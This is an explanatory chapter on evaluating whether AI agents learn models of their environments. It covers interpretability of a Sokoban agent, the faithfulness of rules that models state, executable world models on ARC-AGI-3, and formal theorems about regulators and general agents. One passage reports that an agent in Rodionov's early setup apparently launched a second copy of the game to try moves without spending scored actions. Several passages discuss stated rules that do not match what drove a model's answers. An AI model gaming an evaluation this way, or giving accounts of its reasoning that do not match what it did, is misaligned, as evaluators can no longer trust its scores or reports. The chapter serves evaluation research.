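Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, not to win. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies similar methods to a network trained to reach a goal. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

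Since the agent can see the whole board, reading the positions of the boxes from its network wouldn't prove much. Bush and colleagues looked instead for two facts about the future of each square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off it again, and in which direction.

The researchers labelled each fact up, down, left, right or never. They could do this only after the game had finished, when they knew what the agent had done.

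The network has a grid of activations that lines up with the squares on the board. A linear probe given only the 32 activations for one square predicted both facts far better than a probe given the raw observations. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also changed in ways that looked like planning. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans became better predictions of what it later did.

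To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its activations to represent "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates in each of the network's three layers, with random edits of similar size for comparison:

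| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits worked much more often than the random ones, so the plans influence the agent's actions. The random controls are important because they sometimes succeeded too. Their success also varied among the five random probes, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so a single random edit would have been a poor control.

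*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports a similar result for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Its network represents good future moves, and in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

### State, rule and use

Studies of this kind can support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

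| Claim about the network | Example in the key-and-door game | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It represents the current state | It keeps track of which key it is carrying | A probe reads the fact in new cases and does better than the controls |
| It represents the transition rule | It represents that the blue key won't open a red door | The network's activity or connections reveal what actions would do in new states, including actions the agent wouldn't choose |
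| It uses the rule to choose actions | It leaves the blue key because the door wouldn't open | Changing the represented outcome changes the agent's choice to match |

Agent C, which always takes the red key, shows why the first claim doesn't imply the others. It has to recognise the keys' colours, so a probe could probably read them perfectly, but the agent has no rule connecting the colours to the door.

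Editing the represented state isn't enough to establish the third claim. Suppose an evaluator changes the represented frame colour from red to blue, and the agent picks the blue key. This rules out C's habit, but the agent may have learned only to pick the matching key, without predicting what the door will do. The evaluator would need to edit the predicted outcome, for example from "the door will open" to "the door will stay shut".

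*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) looks for a transition rule in a network that controls a robot arm using camera images. The images already show the scene, so the study tests whether the network's activations predict how its representation of the scene will change after the robot acts. This kind of test covers only the actions the robot takes, so it can't show whether the network also represents the results of other actions.

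The Sokoban network provides better evidence of a transition rule, because researchers have examined its connections as well as its activity. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another agent of the same design, trained on 10 by 10 boards. They found groups of units that each represent movement in one direction. The connections between these units extend a planned path by one square in that direction, which is the change in position that the action causes. Walls produce negative signals that stop the path and can travel back along it, removing the steps that led there.

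These connections encode part of the transition rule. The network applies the same connections at every square, unlike Othello-GPT, whose local heuristics need a separate version for each part of the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. This is good evidence that the agent uses the rule to plan and that the rule isn't tied to one board size, although the agent needed the researchers' adjustment to apply it at that scale.

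Probes can also make a network's plans look less influential than they are. In the same study, edits based on probes for the agent's own movement made the agent take a chosen alternative action 20.7% of the time, while editing the movement units directly worked 53.2% of the time. The probes had given some weight to units that were correlated with the plan but didn't control the action. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the evaluator edited the wrong part of the network.

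### Language models in grid worlds

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language-model agents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. A nonlinear probe applied to the model's activations just before it began to reason identified what was in each cell with about 70% accuracy. The probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but was much less reliable about walls.

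The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. They infer that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze. That is plausible, but some wrong moves would also match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, so the map can't be a complete account of the information the model used.

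In another test, the agent needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key, now useless, in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. An agent that chose its moves only for what they would achieve would have ignored the key.

Okcu and colleagues studied the same model in more detail, in a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, linear probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. But the model's instructions stated whether it had the key and showed the grid, so the probes may have only recovered information from the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) criticizes probing studies for not always distinguishing between representing the world and representing the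 data, and the key-and-door result illustrates why that distinction matters.

The model sometimes failed to act on what it could report. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, it answered correctly that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. They also tried to measure how often its actions failed to match its information across all 3,194 decisions. This overall measure is less convincing than the three cases because they had to infer which outcomes the model preferred. Before the model reasoned, their estimate of those preferences predicted only 29% of its actions in new states, compared with 25% for guessing.

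Their interventions mostly failed. Adding a direction associated with an action made the model choose that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random edit. They edited signals for actions rather than signals for facts about the key or the door, so the result doesn't show whether the model used those facts. Given what happened with the Sokoban probes, they may also have edited the wrong signals.

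Transition rules are harder to find in a language model than states, but there is some evidence that a model can represent them. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, records of experiments in invented environments, then asked it what an action affects and after what delay. A linear probe found substantial information about these causal rules in the model's activations. However, the rules came from records in the model's context, and finding them in its activations doesn't show that it would use them to act.

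Editing the model's written reasoning worked much better than editing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice of action was correct, the model always switched to that action if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%. Even when the probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. But the reasoning didn't reliably show when the model decided. Where the model stated a choice, it had nearly always settled on that action earlier, typically by more than 500 *tokens*, or pieces of text.

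## Checking the rules an agent states

A language-model agent can put its rules into words, and an evaluator can read them without any access to its network. But an agent may win with a wrong rule, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of KA59, or state the right rule and act on something else. An evaluator therefore needs to ask three questions about a stated rule:

- Is it true of the environment?
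- Does it cover situations the agent hasn't met?
- Did it produce the agent's behaviour?

The last question is about *faithfulness*, the degree to which an agent's stated rule or reasoning reflects what actually produced its behaviour.

Suppose that agent C from the key-and-door game, which always takes the red key, can also write. It might state any of these rules:

| C's statement | True? | Covers blue frames? | Fits what C does? |
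|---|---|---|---|
| "The key must match the frame" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The red key opens every door" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The red key opens a red door" | Yes | No | Only on red frames |

An evaluator who checked only whether C's statements were true would give C full marks for the first one, even though C will later carry the red key to a blue door.

### People who can do it but can't say how

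People's skills and their explanations can also come apart. In 1984 the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. At each step, a person chose the size of the workforce and saw how much sugar the factory produced. The aim was to reach a target output and hold it there. The computer calculated output as

P = 2W − P₀ + e

where P is the new output and P₀ the previous one, both in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and e is −1, 0 or 1 at random. Under this rule, a constant workforce doesn't give a constant output. Ignoring e, a factory that has just made 6,000 tons will make 12,000 with 900 workers, then 6,000 again with the same 900.

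With practice, people got better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not their control. The explanation helped them control the factory only when they also had to talk through their choices as they made them.

The skilled players may have remembered what had worked in particular cases rather than learned an unspoken version of the formula. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that people did better in situations they had already handled successfully than in new ones. In the same year, Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry argued that people who control the factory well see fewer different situations, so they have less chance to learn how it responds. The taxi networks trained only on efficient routes had a similar problem.

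DiscoveryWorld, a benchmark that Peter Jansen and colleagues released in 2024, scores success and explanation separately. Its 120 tasks ask an agent to do simple science in a simulated world. In one group, the agent must find how a crystal's resonance frequency depends on a property such as its density, then use this relationship to tune the crystals and start a reactor. Three scores record whether the agent completed the task, took the relevant steps, and discovered the relationship. An agent that tried frequencies until the reactor started could complete the task without explaining anything, while one that found the relationship but mistyped a frequency would get credit for the discovery but not for the task.

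### Grading the rules behind correct answers

Beger and colleagues compared models' answers with the rules they stated on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The researchers counted each of the 480 new grids as a task. They asked three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to return a rule along with each answer.

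The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- *Intended* rules capture the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- *Unintended* rules fit all the examples but rely on something else.
- *Incorrect* rules don't fit the examples.

One person graded each rule and a second reviewed the grade. Four people independently graded the same 192 rules to test how much the grades depended on the grader. Pairs of graders agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

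In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and the designers meant the choice of numbers to be arbitrary. Claude's rule was to "find all values that appear with the minimum frequency in the input grid" and then take the second smallest. This rule fits every example and gave the right answer, but it could fail if someone swapped the numbers for two colours.

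With text, o3 got 75.6% of the tasks right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. That share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because it comes from an earlier study that collected rules only for correct answers, and Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of those. If every unclassified rule had been unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the real gap may well be smaller than reported. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the order of the number codes. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people given the text version would use similar shortcuts.

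The results for images were the opposite. The table shows how often each model answered correctly and how often it stated the intended rule, as percentages of all 480 tasks. For text, the intended-rule percentages are calculated from the researchers' breakdown of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Text: right answer | Text: intended rule | Images: right answer | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
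| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 58 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

Even when o3 worked from images and stated the intended rule, it got the answer wrong about half the time. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, which means much of its difficulty was in seeing the puzzle rather than finding the rule.

In the text results, o3 beat Claude by about 21 points on accuracy, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude lost about four points by returning correct grids in the wrong format. Most of o3's remaining lead came from answers it reached with rules the designers hadn't intended.

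A rule can fit all the examples without being the intended one. Such a rule isn't false, and Beger and colleagues are careful not to call it an error, but it matters whether it fails in new cases. Just over half of o3's wrong text answers came with a rule of this kind, so these rules did hurt its accuracy.

To see whether models depend on the digits that represent colours, the researchers replaced all ten with symbols such as "?" and "&" in two related sets of puzzles. On the older set, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. It also fell on the newer set. The drop could mean that GPT-5.2 used shortcuts based on the digits, but it may also have had more practice reading grids of digits than grids of symbols. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better control, since it would keep the familiar format and disrupt only the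 rules that depend on the digits' numerical order.

The percentages aren't estimates for current models, because newer models have overtaken all three. They also describe single attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule got the same grade on all three runs in only about 55% of cases, although the overall rates stayed stable. A rule that a model states once may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do on its next attempt.

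### Did the stated rule produce the answer?

The simplest test of faithfulness is to apply the stated rule by hand and see whether it gives the model's answer. Beger and colleagues did this for every task with a usable rule and answer. The rule gave the model's answer in at least 92% of cases for each model, and in 98.1% for o3 with text.

A match between an agent's answer and its stated rule is weak evidence that it used that rule when several rules give the same answer. If Claude says it picked the second smallest number and the result is also the colour in the middle, we can't tell from the answer which rule it used. Wrong answers are more informative because they can match the stated rule without matching the intended one. By the researchers' breakdown, o3 gave about 61 wrong text answers along with an unintended rule. Since its answers and rules disagreed in only about nine tasks, at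 least 50 of those wrong answers must have matched the stated rule. That is good evidence that o3's rules were usually connected to its answers, though it could still have settled on a grid and then written a rule to describe it.

A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Their procedure has four steps:

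1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation should help to answer.
3. A person reads the original question, answer and explanation, and infers how the model would answer each new question, or says that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The model answers the new questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the person's predictions.

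They then calculate

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the person could make a prediction

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

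On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had precision between 77% and 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model defend an answer it had rejected, so the test can detect a bad explanation. Having the model reason before it answered showed no clear advantage over asking for an explanation afterwards.

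People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Sounding sensible is therefore a poor reason to trust an agent's account, at least for models of that generation.

An explanation can be faithful and still have low precision. A model might actually apply the rule "omnivores can use chopsticks" but answer that pigs can't because it fails to classify them as omnivores. Chen and colleagues told their human predictors to fill such gaps with their own knowledge, so the model's factual mistakes lower the measured precision of its explanations.

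High precision can also mislead, because a person may be able to predict the model's answers from the original question alone. Later studies therefore ask for predictions both with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with people and language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

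ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the predictor, x the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the new input and e the explanation. If ŷ₂ is right more often than ŷ₁, the explanation has added something.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. It reports that, for every model it covers, the model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour, and it concludes that these explanations reveal information that an outside observer lacks. These findings are more encouraging than the 2023 result but compatible with it, since explanations can improve predictions and still leave many of them wrong.

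An evaluator could use the same method on a key-and-door agent. Suppose the agent explains that it took the red key because the frame was red. One group of predictors sees a recording of the win, and another also sees the explanation. Both groups predict which key the agent will take when the frame is blue. They shouldn't have to predict its exact route, because many routes lead to the same key. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) makes a similar allowance for written summaries, where an explanation can narrow down what a model will write but can't determine the wording.

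The new cases still have to include some where the possible explanations predict different choices. Agent E, which takes the red key for a red frame and the blue key for all others, might say that it matches the colours. That explanation would predict its choices perfectly until a green frame appeared and Agent E took the blue key.

### GPT-6 Astra's notes

Agents that play long games often write down rules for their own use, not for an evaluator. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote notes in shorthand on ARC-AGI-3. One entry that ARC Prize published reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other entries gave the coordinates of controls or a planned order of changes, such as extending one mechanism before shortening another.

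An evaluator can check entries like these against the game more easily than a paragraph of prose. But the published examples mostly record states and plans, so they give little evidence of whether Astra knew the transition rule.

With the Standard harness, Astra chose which notes to carry forward, so the notes probably affected its later moves. But Astra scored much higher when the harness also preserved its private reasoning, so the notes must have left out a lot of useful information. An evaluator who read only the notes would underestimate what Astra had learned.

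When Astra could run code, it also wrote programs for each game. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it built one program to find routes, others to model combat and patrol movement, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

### Rules written as programs

A rule stated in prose can be vague. For example, "Stations refuel the player" leaves open whether a station works twice, but a program that simulates the game has to either refuel the player the second time or not. An evaluator can run the program on past actions to check whether it gives the right results, and on new actions to see what it predicts.

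Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that writes its account of each game in Python. The agent receives empty templates for the game's state, its transition rule and a planner, with no information about any particular game. Its instructions are to:

1. Run the program on every recorded action and compare the predicted screens with the real ones.
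2. Correct any mismatch.
3. Simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules.
4. Search within the program for moves that complete the level.
5. Play those moves one at a time, stopping if the real screen differs from the prediction.

With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. With GPT-5.4, it solved eight and scored 41.3%. Rodionov suspects that the agent often commits too early to a wrong program and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. He suggests having the agent keep several competing hypotheses and choose actions that could disprove the current one.

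An evaluator also has to know where the agent's predictions come from. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, which would have let it try out moves without using up scored actions. With such a copy, an agent can predict every result perfectly without knowing any rules. Rodionov has since blocked this and discarded the affected results.

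### Does writing a program help?

The first agent combined a program, repeated simplification and checks against past screens, so its score couldn't show which of these helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compares four versions:

- The *text* version keeps a written description of the game.
- The *program* version also keeps a program and a planner, organised however it likes.
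- The *simplification* version also receives regular prompts to simplify its program.
- The *verification* version also receives fixed templates and tools that compare its program with every recorded screen.

All four could write and run code, so the text version could still use a quick script to work something out. Each version played the 25 public games once with each model and effort setting, and earned these average scores:

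| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program clearly helped in only one of the four settings, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of effort. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, perhaps because rewriting an account of the game that isn't yet stable can damage it. The verification version scored highest in every setting, but by Rodionov's measure it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the text version.

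Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. In the bottom row, the verification version's average is 2.3 points above the text version's, but a single game can shift that gap by more. On one game, the verification version scored 4.76 and the text version scored 90.56, which lowered the verification version's average by 3.4 points relative to the text version's. The verification version also received templates that the others lacked, so the checks may not be the only reason it scored higher.

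Rodionov later tested updated text and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The verification version scored 98.8, while the text version scored 96.0 with less than a third of the computation. So a strong enough model can win these games efficiently without maintaining a program. However, the games were public before the model's release, so it may have encountered them in training.

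The comparison measures the agents' success, not the accuracy of their rules. The text version may have known the same rules as the verification version and written them in prose, or it may have won with worse ones. To find out, someone would have to ask both versions to predict the results of actions neither had tried.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, found a larger benefit from programs. Their harness, also called Schema, lets a language model write a program P and then reports every past step where its prediction was wrong:

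mismatches(P) = {i : P's prediction at step i disagrees with the observation}

P passes if this set is empty. The harness can also search for plans within P, and it interrupts a plan as soon as a prediction fails. With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games, while the same model scored 58.7% in its usual coding harness.

Zeng and colleagues then changed one part of Schema at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines:

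| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9 |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check against past steps | 62.3 |
| No planning tools | 59.2 |
| No interruption when a prediction fails | 52.4 |

Here, replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. The games were harder than Rodionov's average game, which may have made exact simulation more valuable. The two studies also used programs differently. Removing the interruptions hurt Schema's performance most. Rodionov's verification version had a tool that could interrupt a plan in the same way, but his prompts in the second study never mentioned it.

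In the logs for AR25, the game with movable mirrors, an agent without the check against past steps revised its program to identify the active piece. The change improved the program's predictions on the current level, but the share of past steps it predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The check would have revealed that the new rule contradicted earlier evidence.

An agent can also play poorly with a program that passes. When the fifth level of LS20 began, a version of the system without planning tools had a program that reproduced all 252 recorded steps. It still took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system, because it had to work out its routes without those tools.

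### Why a program can fit the past and still be wrong

LS20 has stations that refill the player's energy, each of which works only once. An agent that has never tried to reuse a station has seen nothing that contradicts a program in which stations can be reused. In a run without interruptions, Schema's agent assumed on the second level that stations could be reused. It kept going for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy.

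Checks against past observations can't prevent this kind of error, because they cover only actions the agent has taken. The key-and-door game has four combinations of key and frame colour, and the door either opens or stays shut for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If the agent has only tried the red key on a red frame, eight of these rules still fit every observation, however many times it has won.

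The number of possible rules that fit what an agent has seen grows quickly in larger games. Suppose an agent has tried 150 of the 200 combinations of state and action in the small level that an exhaustive search could solve. Even if each of the 50 untried combinations had only two possible results, 2⁵⁰ different tables of results, or about a thousand trillion, would fit the agent's observations.

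Simplicity rules out most of these, but it can also favour the wrong one. If an agent has only used the red key on red frames, the simplest program that fits is one in which any key opens any door. Asking the agent to simplify its program would push it towards this mistake, and replaying past screens would not reveal it. The agent would have to try the blue key on a red frame to find out whether it works.

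A program could also pass by storing the recorded screens and replaying them. Rodionov's verifier partly guards against this by warning when a program uses an override to reproduce a visual detail that its rules don't account for. Rodionov treats each override as a sign that some rule is still missing.

Predictions that the agent makes before acting are much better evidence, especially in situations unlike those it used to write the program. Zeng and colleagues give an example from MazeBench, a large three-dimensional world of connected rooms. Their agent learned in one room that the player slides on ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a different ice maze, added the new layout to its program and planned a route of 38 actions. Every result matched the program's prediction. This is good evidence that its rule for ice was general, though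 the agent tested only the moves on that route.

An evaluator with access to the real game can start it and the agent's program from the same state, choose actions the agent has never taken there, and compare the results. Each disagreement identifies a specific mistake in the agent's rules. The test should include actions the agent would normally avoid, such as returning to a used station, because a record of sensible play is least likely to contain them.

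A program might pass this test and still not guide the agent. Rodionov's agent and the one from Zeng and colleagues can both choose moves without searching for them in their programs. To test whether a program affects behaviour, an evaluator could secretly change one rule in it, for example so that the blue key opens red doors, and give the agent a new level with the blue key nearby. An agent that relies on its program should pick up the blue key. If it still takes the red one, its rule comes from somewhere else.

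## When broad success proves that an agent models its environment

An evaluator may not have the time or access to inspect an agent's network or test its stated rules, and would then have to judge from performance alone whether the agent models its environment. Success at one goal doesn't prove that it does, since all four key-and-door agents win the practice level. But an agent that succeeds at many different goals in the same environment has fewer ways to do so without knowing the rules, and theorists have tried to work out how much success is enough to guarantee a model.

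### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove this is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. People often cite the title as proof that anything that controls its environment well contains a model of it.

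The theorem proves much less than that. A regulator counts as successful if it minimises the *entropy* of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Under strong assumptions, the simplest regulator that does this is deterministic, so it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to responses as a model. But Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, point out that the mapping could assign the same response to every state. For example, if keeping a valve shut holds a tank at a constant level in all weather, the ideal regulator always keeps it shut, and the mapping contains no information about the weather.

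Predictability is also a strange standard of success, because an agent that failed the key-and-door level the same way every time would have an entropy of zero. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticizes the 1970 paper for making misleading claims and never clearly stating what it shows.

### Success at many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, and a version of their paper titled *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the full argument. They show that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must carry an approximate copy of the transition rule in its choices. The theorem assumes that:

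- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice when given the same history and goal;
- the agent can take on any goal from a certain class, and does well enough at all of them.

The original key-and-door game breaks the second assumption, because an agent that fails its only try at the door can't go back. The theorem would apply to a version in which the door locks again after each try.

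A goal in this class is a sequence of steps, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next moment, or eventually. For example, a goal might be to eventually reach the door with the red key and turn the key, then have the door open at the next moment. A goal can also include alternative sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

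"Well enough" means that for every goal up to depth n, the agent satisfies

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

An observer who knows this can use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P of any transition. The estimate P̂ satisfies

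|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound on the error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals and as its failure rate falls. Goal length matters more than perfect performance, since making the length n about four times as large halves the bound, while raising the failure rate δ from 0 to 0.5 makes it only about 1.4 times as large. If the environment involves no chance, P is always 0 or 1, so the bound is zero for any failure rate below 1.

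### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose that the lock is worn, so the matching key opens the door only 70% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent has learned this can offer it a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then try the door 100 times and have it open at most k times;
- step right first, then try the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

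The first step commits the agent to one alternative, so the evaluator can stop watching after that. Each try adds two steps to the goal, turning the key and seeing the result, so 100 tries give a depth of 201. The chance of each alternative comes from the binomial distribution:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.1% | 97.9% | Right |
| 65 | 16.3% | 83.7% | Right |
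| 69 | 45.1% | 54.9% | Right |
| 70 | 53.8% | 46.2% | Left |
| 75 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Left |

As the evaluator raises k from 0, an ideal agent steps right until k reaches 70 and then switches to left. Dividing 70 by the number of tries gives 0.70, the true probability. (The algorithm printed in the paper first subtracts a half, which gives 0.695.)

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. An agent with failure rate δ can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative's chance is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent must switch at exactly 70. With 0.2 it must switch somewhere from 69 to 71, and with 0.5 somewhere from 68 to 72. The general bound allows an error of 6.5 percentage points in that last case, so it is quite conservative.

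"At most 70 openings" covers an enormous number of possible sequences. Richens and colleagues also give a simpler method that compares unbroken runs. If the chance of opening is 70%, the chance of ten openings in a row is 2.8%, compared with 9% for two failures in a row and 2.7% for three. An ideal agent would therefore prefer two failures to ten openings, but ten openings to three failures. This switch gives an estimate of 72%, and longer runs would give a more precise one. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that a method like this works even if the agent is good only at goals with two alternatives.

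Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole transition rule. Richens and colleagues tried this on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With the run method and goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. Asking about longer runs barely helped with the least experienced agents, whose error was still 0.155 at depth 600, because the method can recover only what an agent has learned.

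All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's conditions. The method's success with them suggests that it can work on agents that are good only on average. But Richens and colleagues had built every agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model the agent already has, but it doesn't test whether an agent not built to learn a model would acquire one.

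### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Suppose a door has a lever that opens it 70% of the time and a button that opens it 20% of the time. An agent that wants the door open right after its first action needs to know only that the lever is better. It would make the same choice if the two worked 99% and 98% of the time.

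Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals doesn't limit any single transition probability. The lever's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, including 0 if the button never works either. The longer goals reveal more because the agent must compare the chances of different numbers of successes, which depend on the probability itself.

### Success under many changes

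An earlier theorem concerns agents that keep one goal while their environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent making good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which describes what causes what as well as what tends to occur together.

Suppose two doctors have learned on one ward that infected patients usually have a fever, but only one of them knows that infection causes fever, and not the reverse. Both could make equally good decisions on that ward. They then move to a ward where everyone has taken a drug that lowers fevers. The doctor who knows only the correlation may conclude that the patients with normal temperatures are healthy. The other will realise that lowering the fever hasn't cured the infection.

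The proof uses a switching point, as in the door example. The evaluator mixes two changes to the environment in varying proportions, tells the agent the mixture, and finds the proportion at which the agent switches decisions. Enough of these switching points reveal the causal links and probabilities for nearly every environment the theorem covers. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

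The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although the agent is told what has changed. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a patient, so it doesn't apply to an agent that moves keys or pushes boxes. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it.

The two theorems involve different kinds of knowledge. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged environment if it knows what state follows each action, even if it can't tell whether one feature of that state causes another or the two merely change together. It needs to know the difference if it has to cope when someone alters one of those features. Success at many goals in one environment is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success across many altered environments, which is another reason to use transfer tests.

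### How demanding the conditions are

Few real tests come close to meeting these conditions. The theorem about many goals requires the agent to do well on goals about every combination of state, action and next state. Even a small ARC-AGI-3 level with 40 states and 5 actions has 40 × 5 × 40 = 8,000 of these combinations, but only one goal. WorldTest comes closer because the agent explores without knowing the details of its challenge, but each environment still poses only a few problems.

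Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer can learn from an agent that is optimal for a single goal. They start with no information about an environment of n states and m actions, and then learn which policy earns the most reward. They consider policies that pick one action for each state, of which there are mⁿ. Each is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides

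log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

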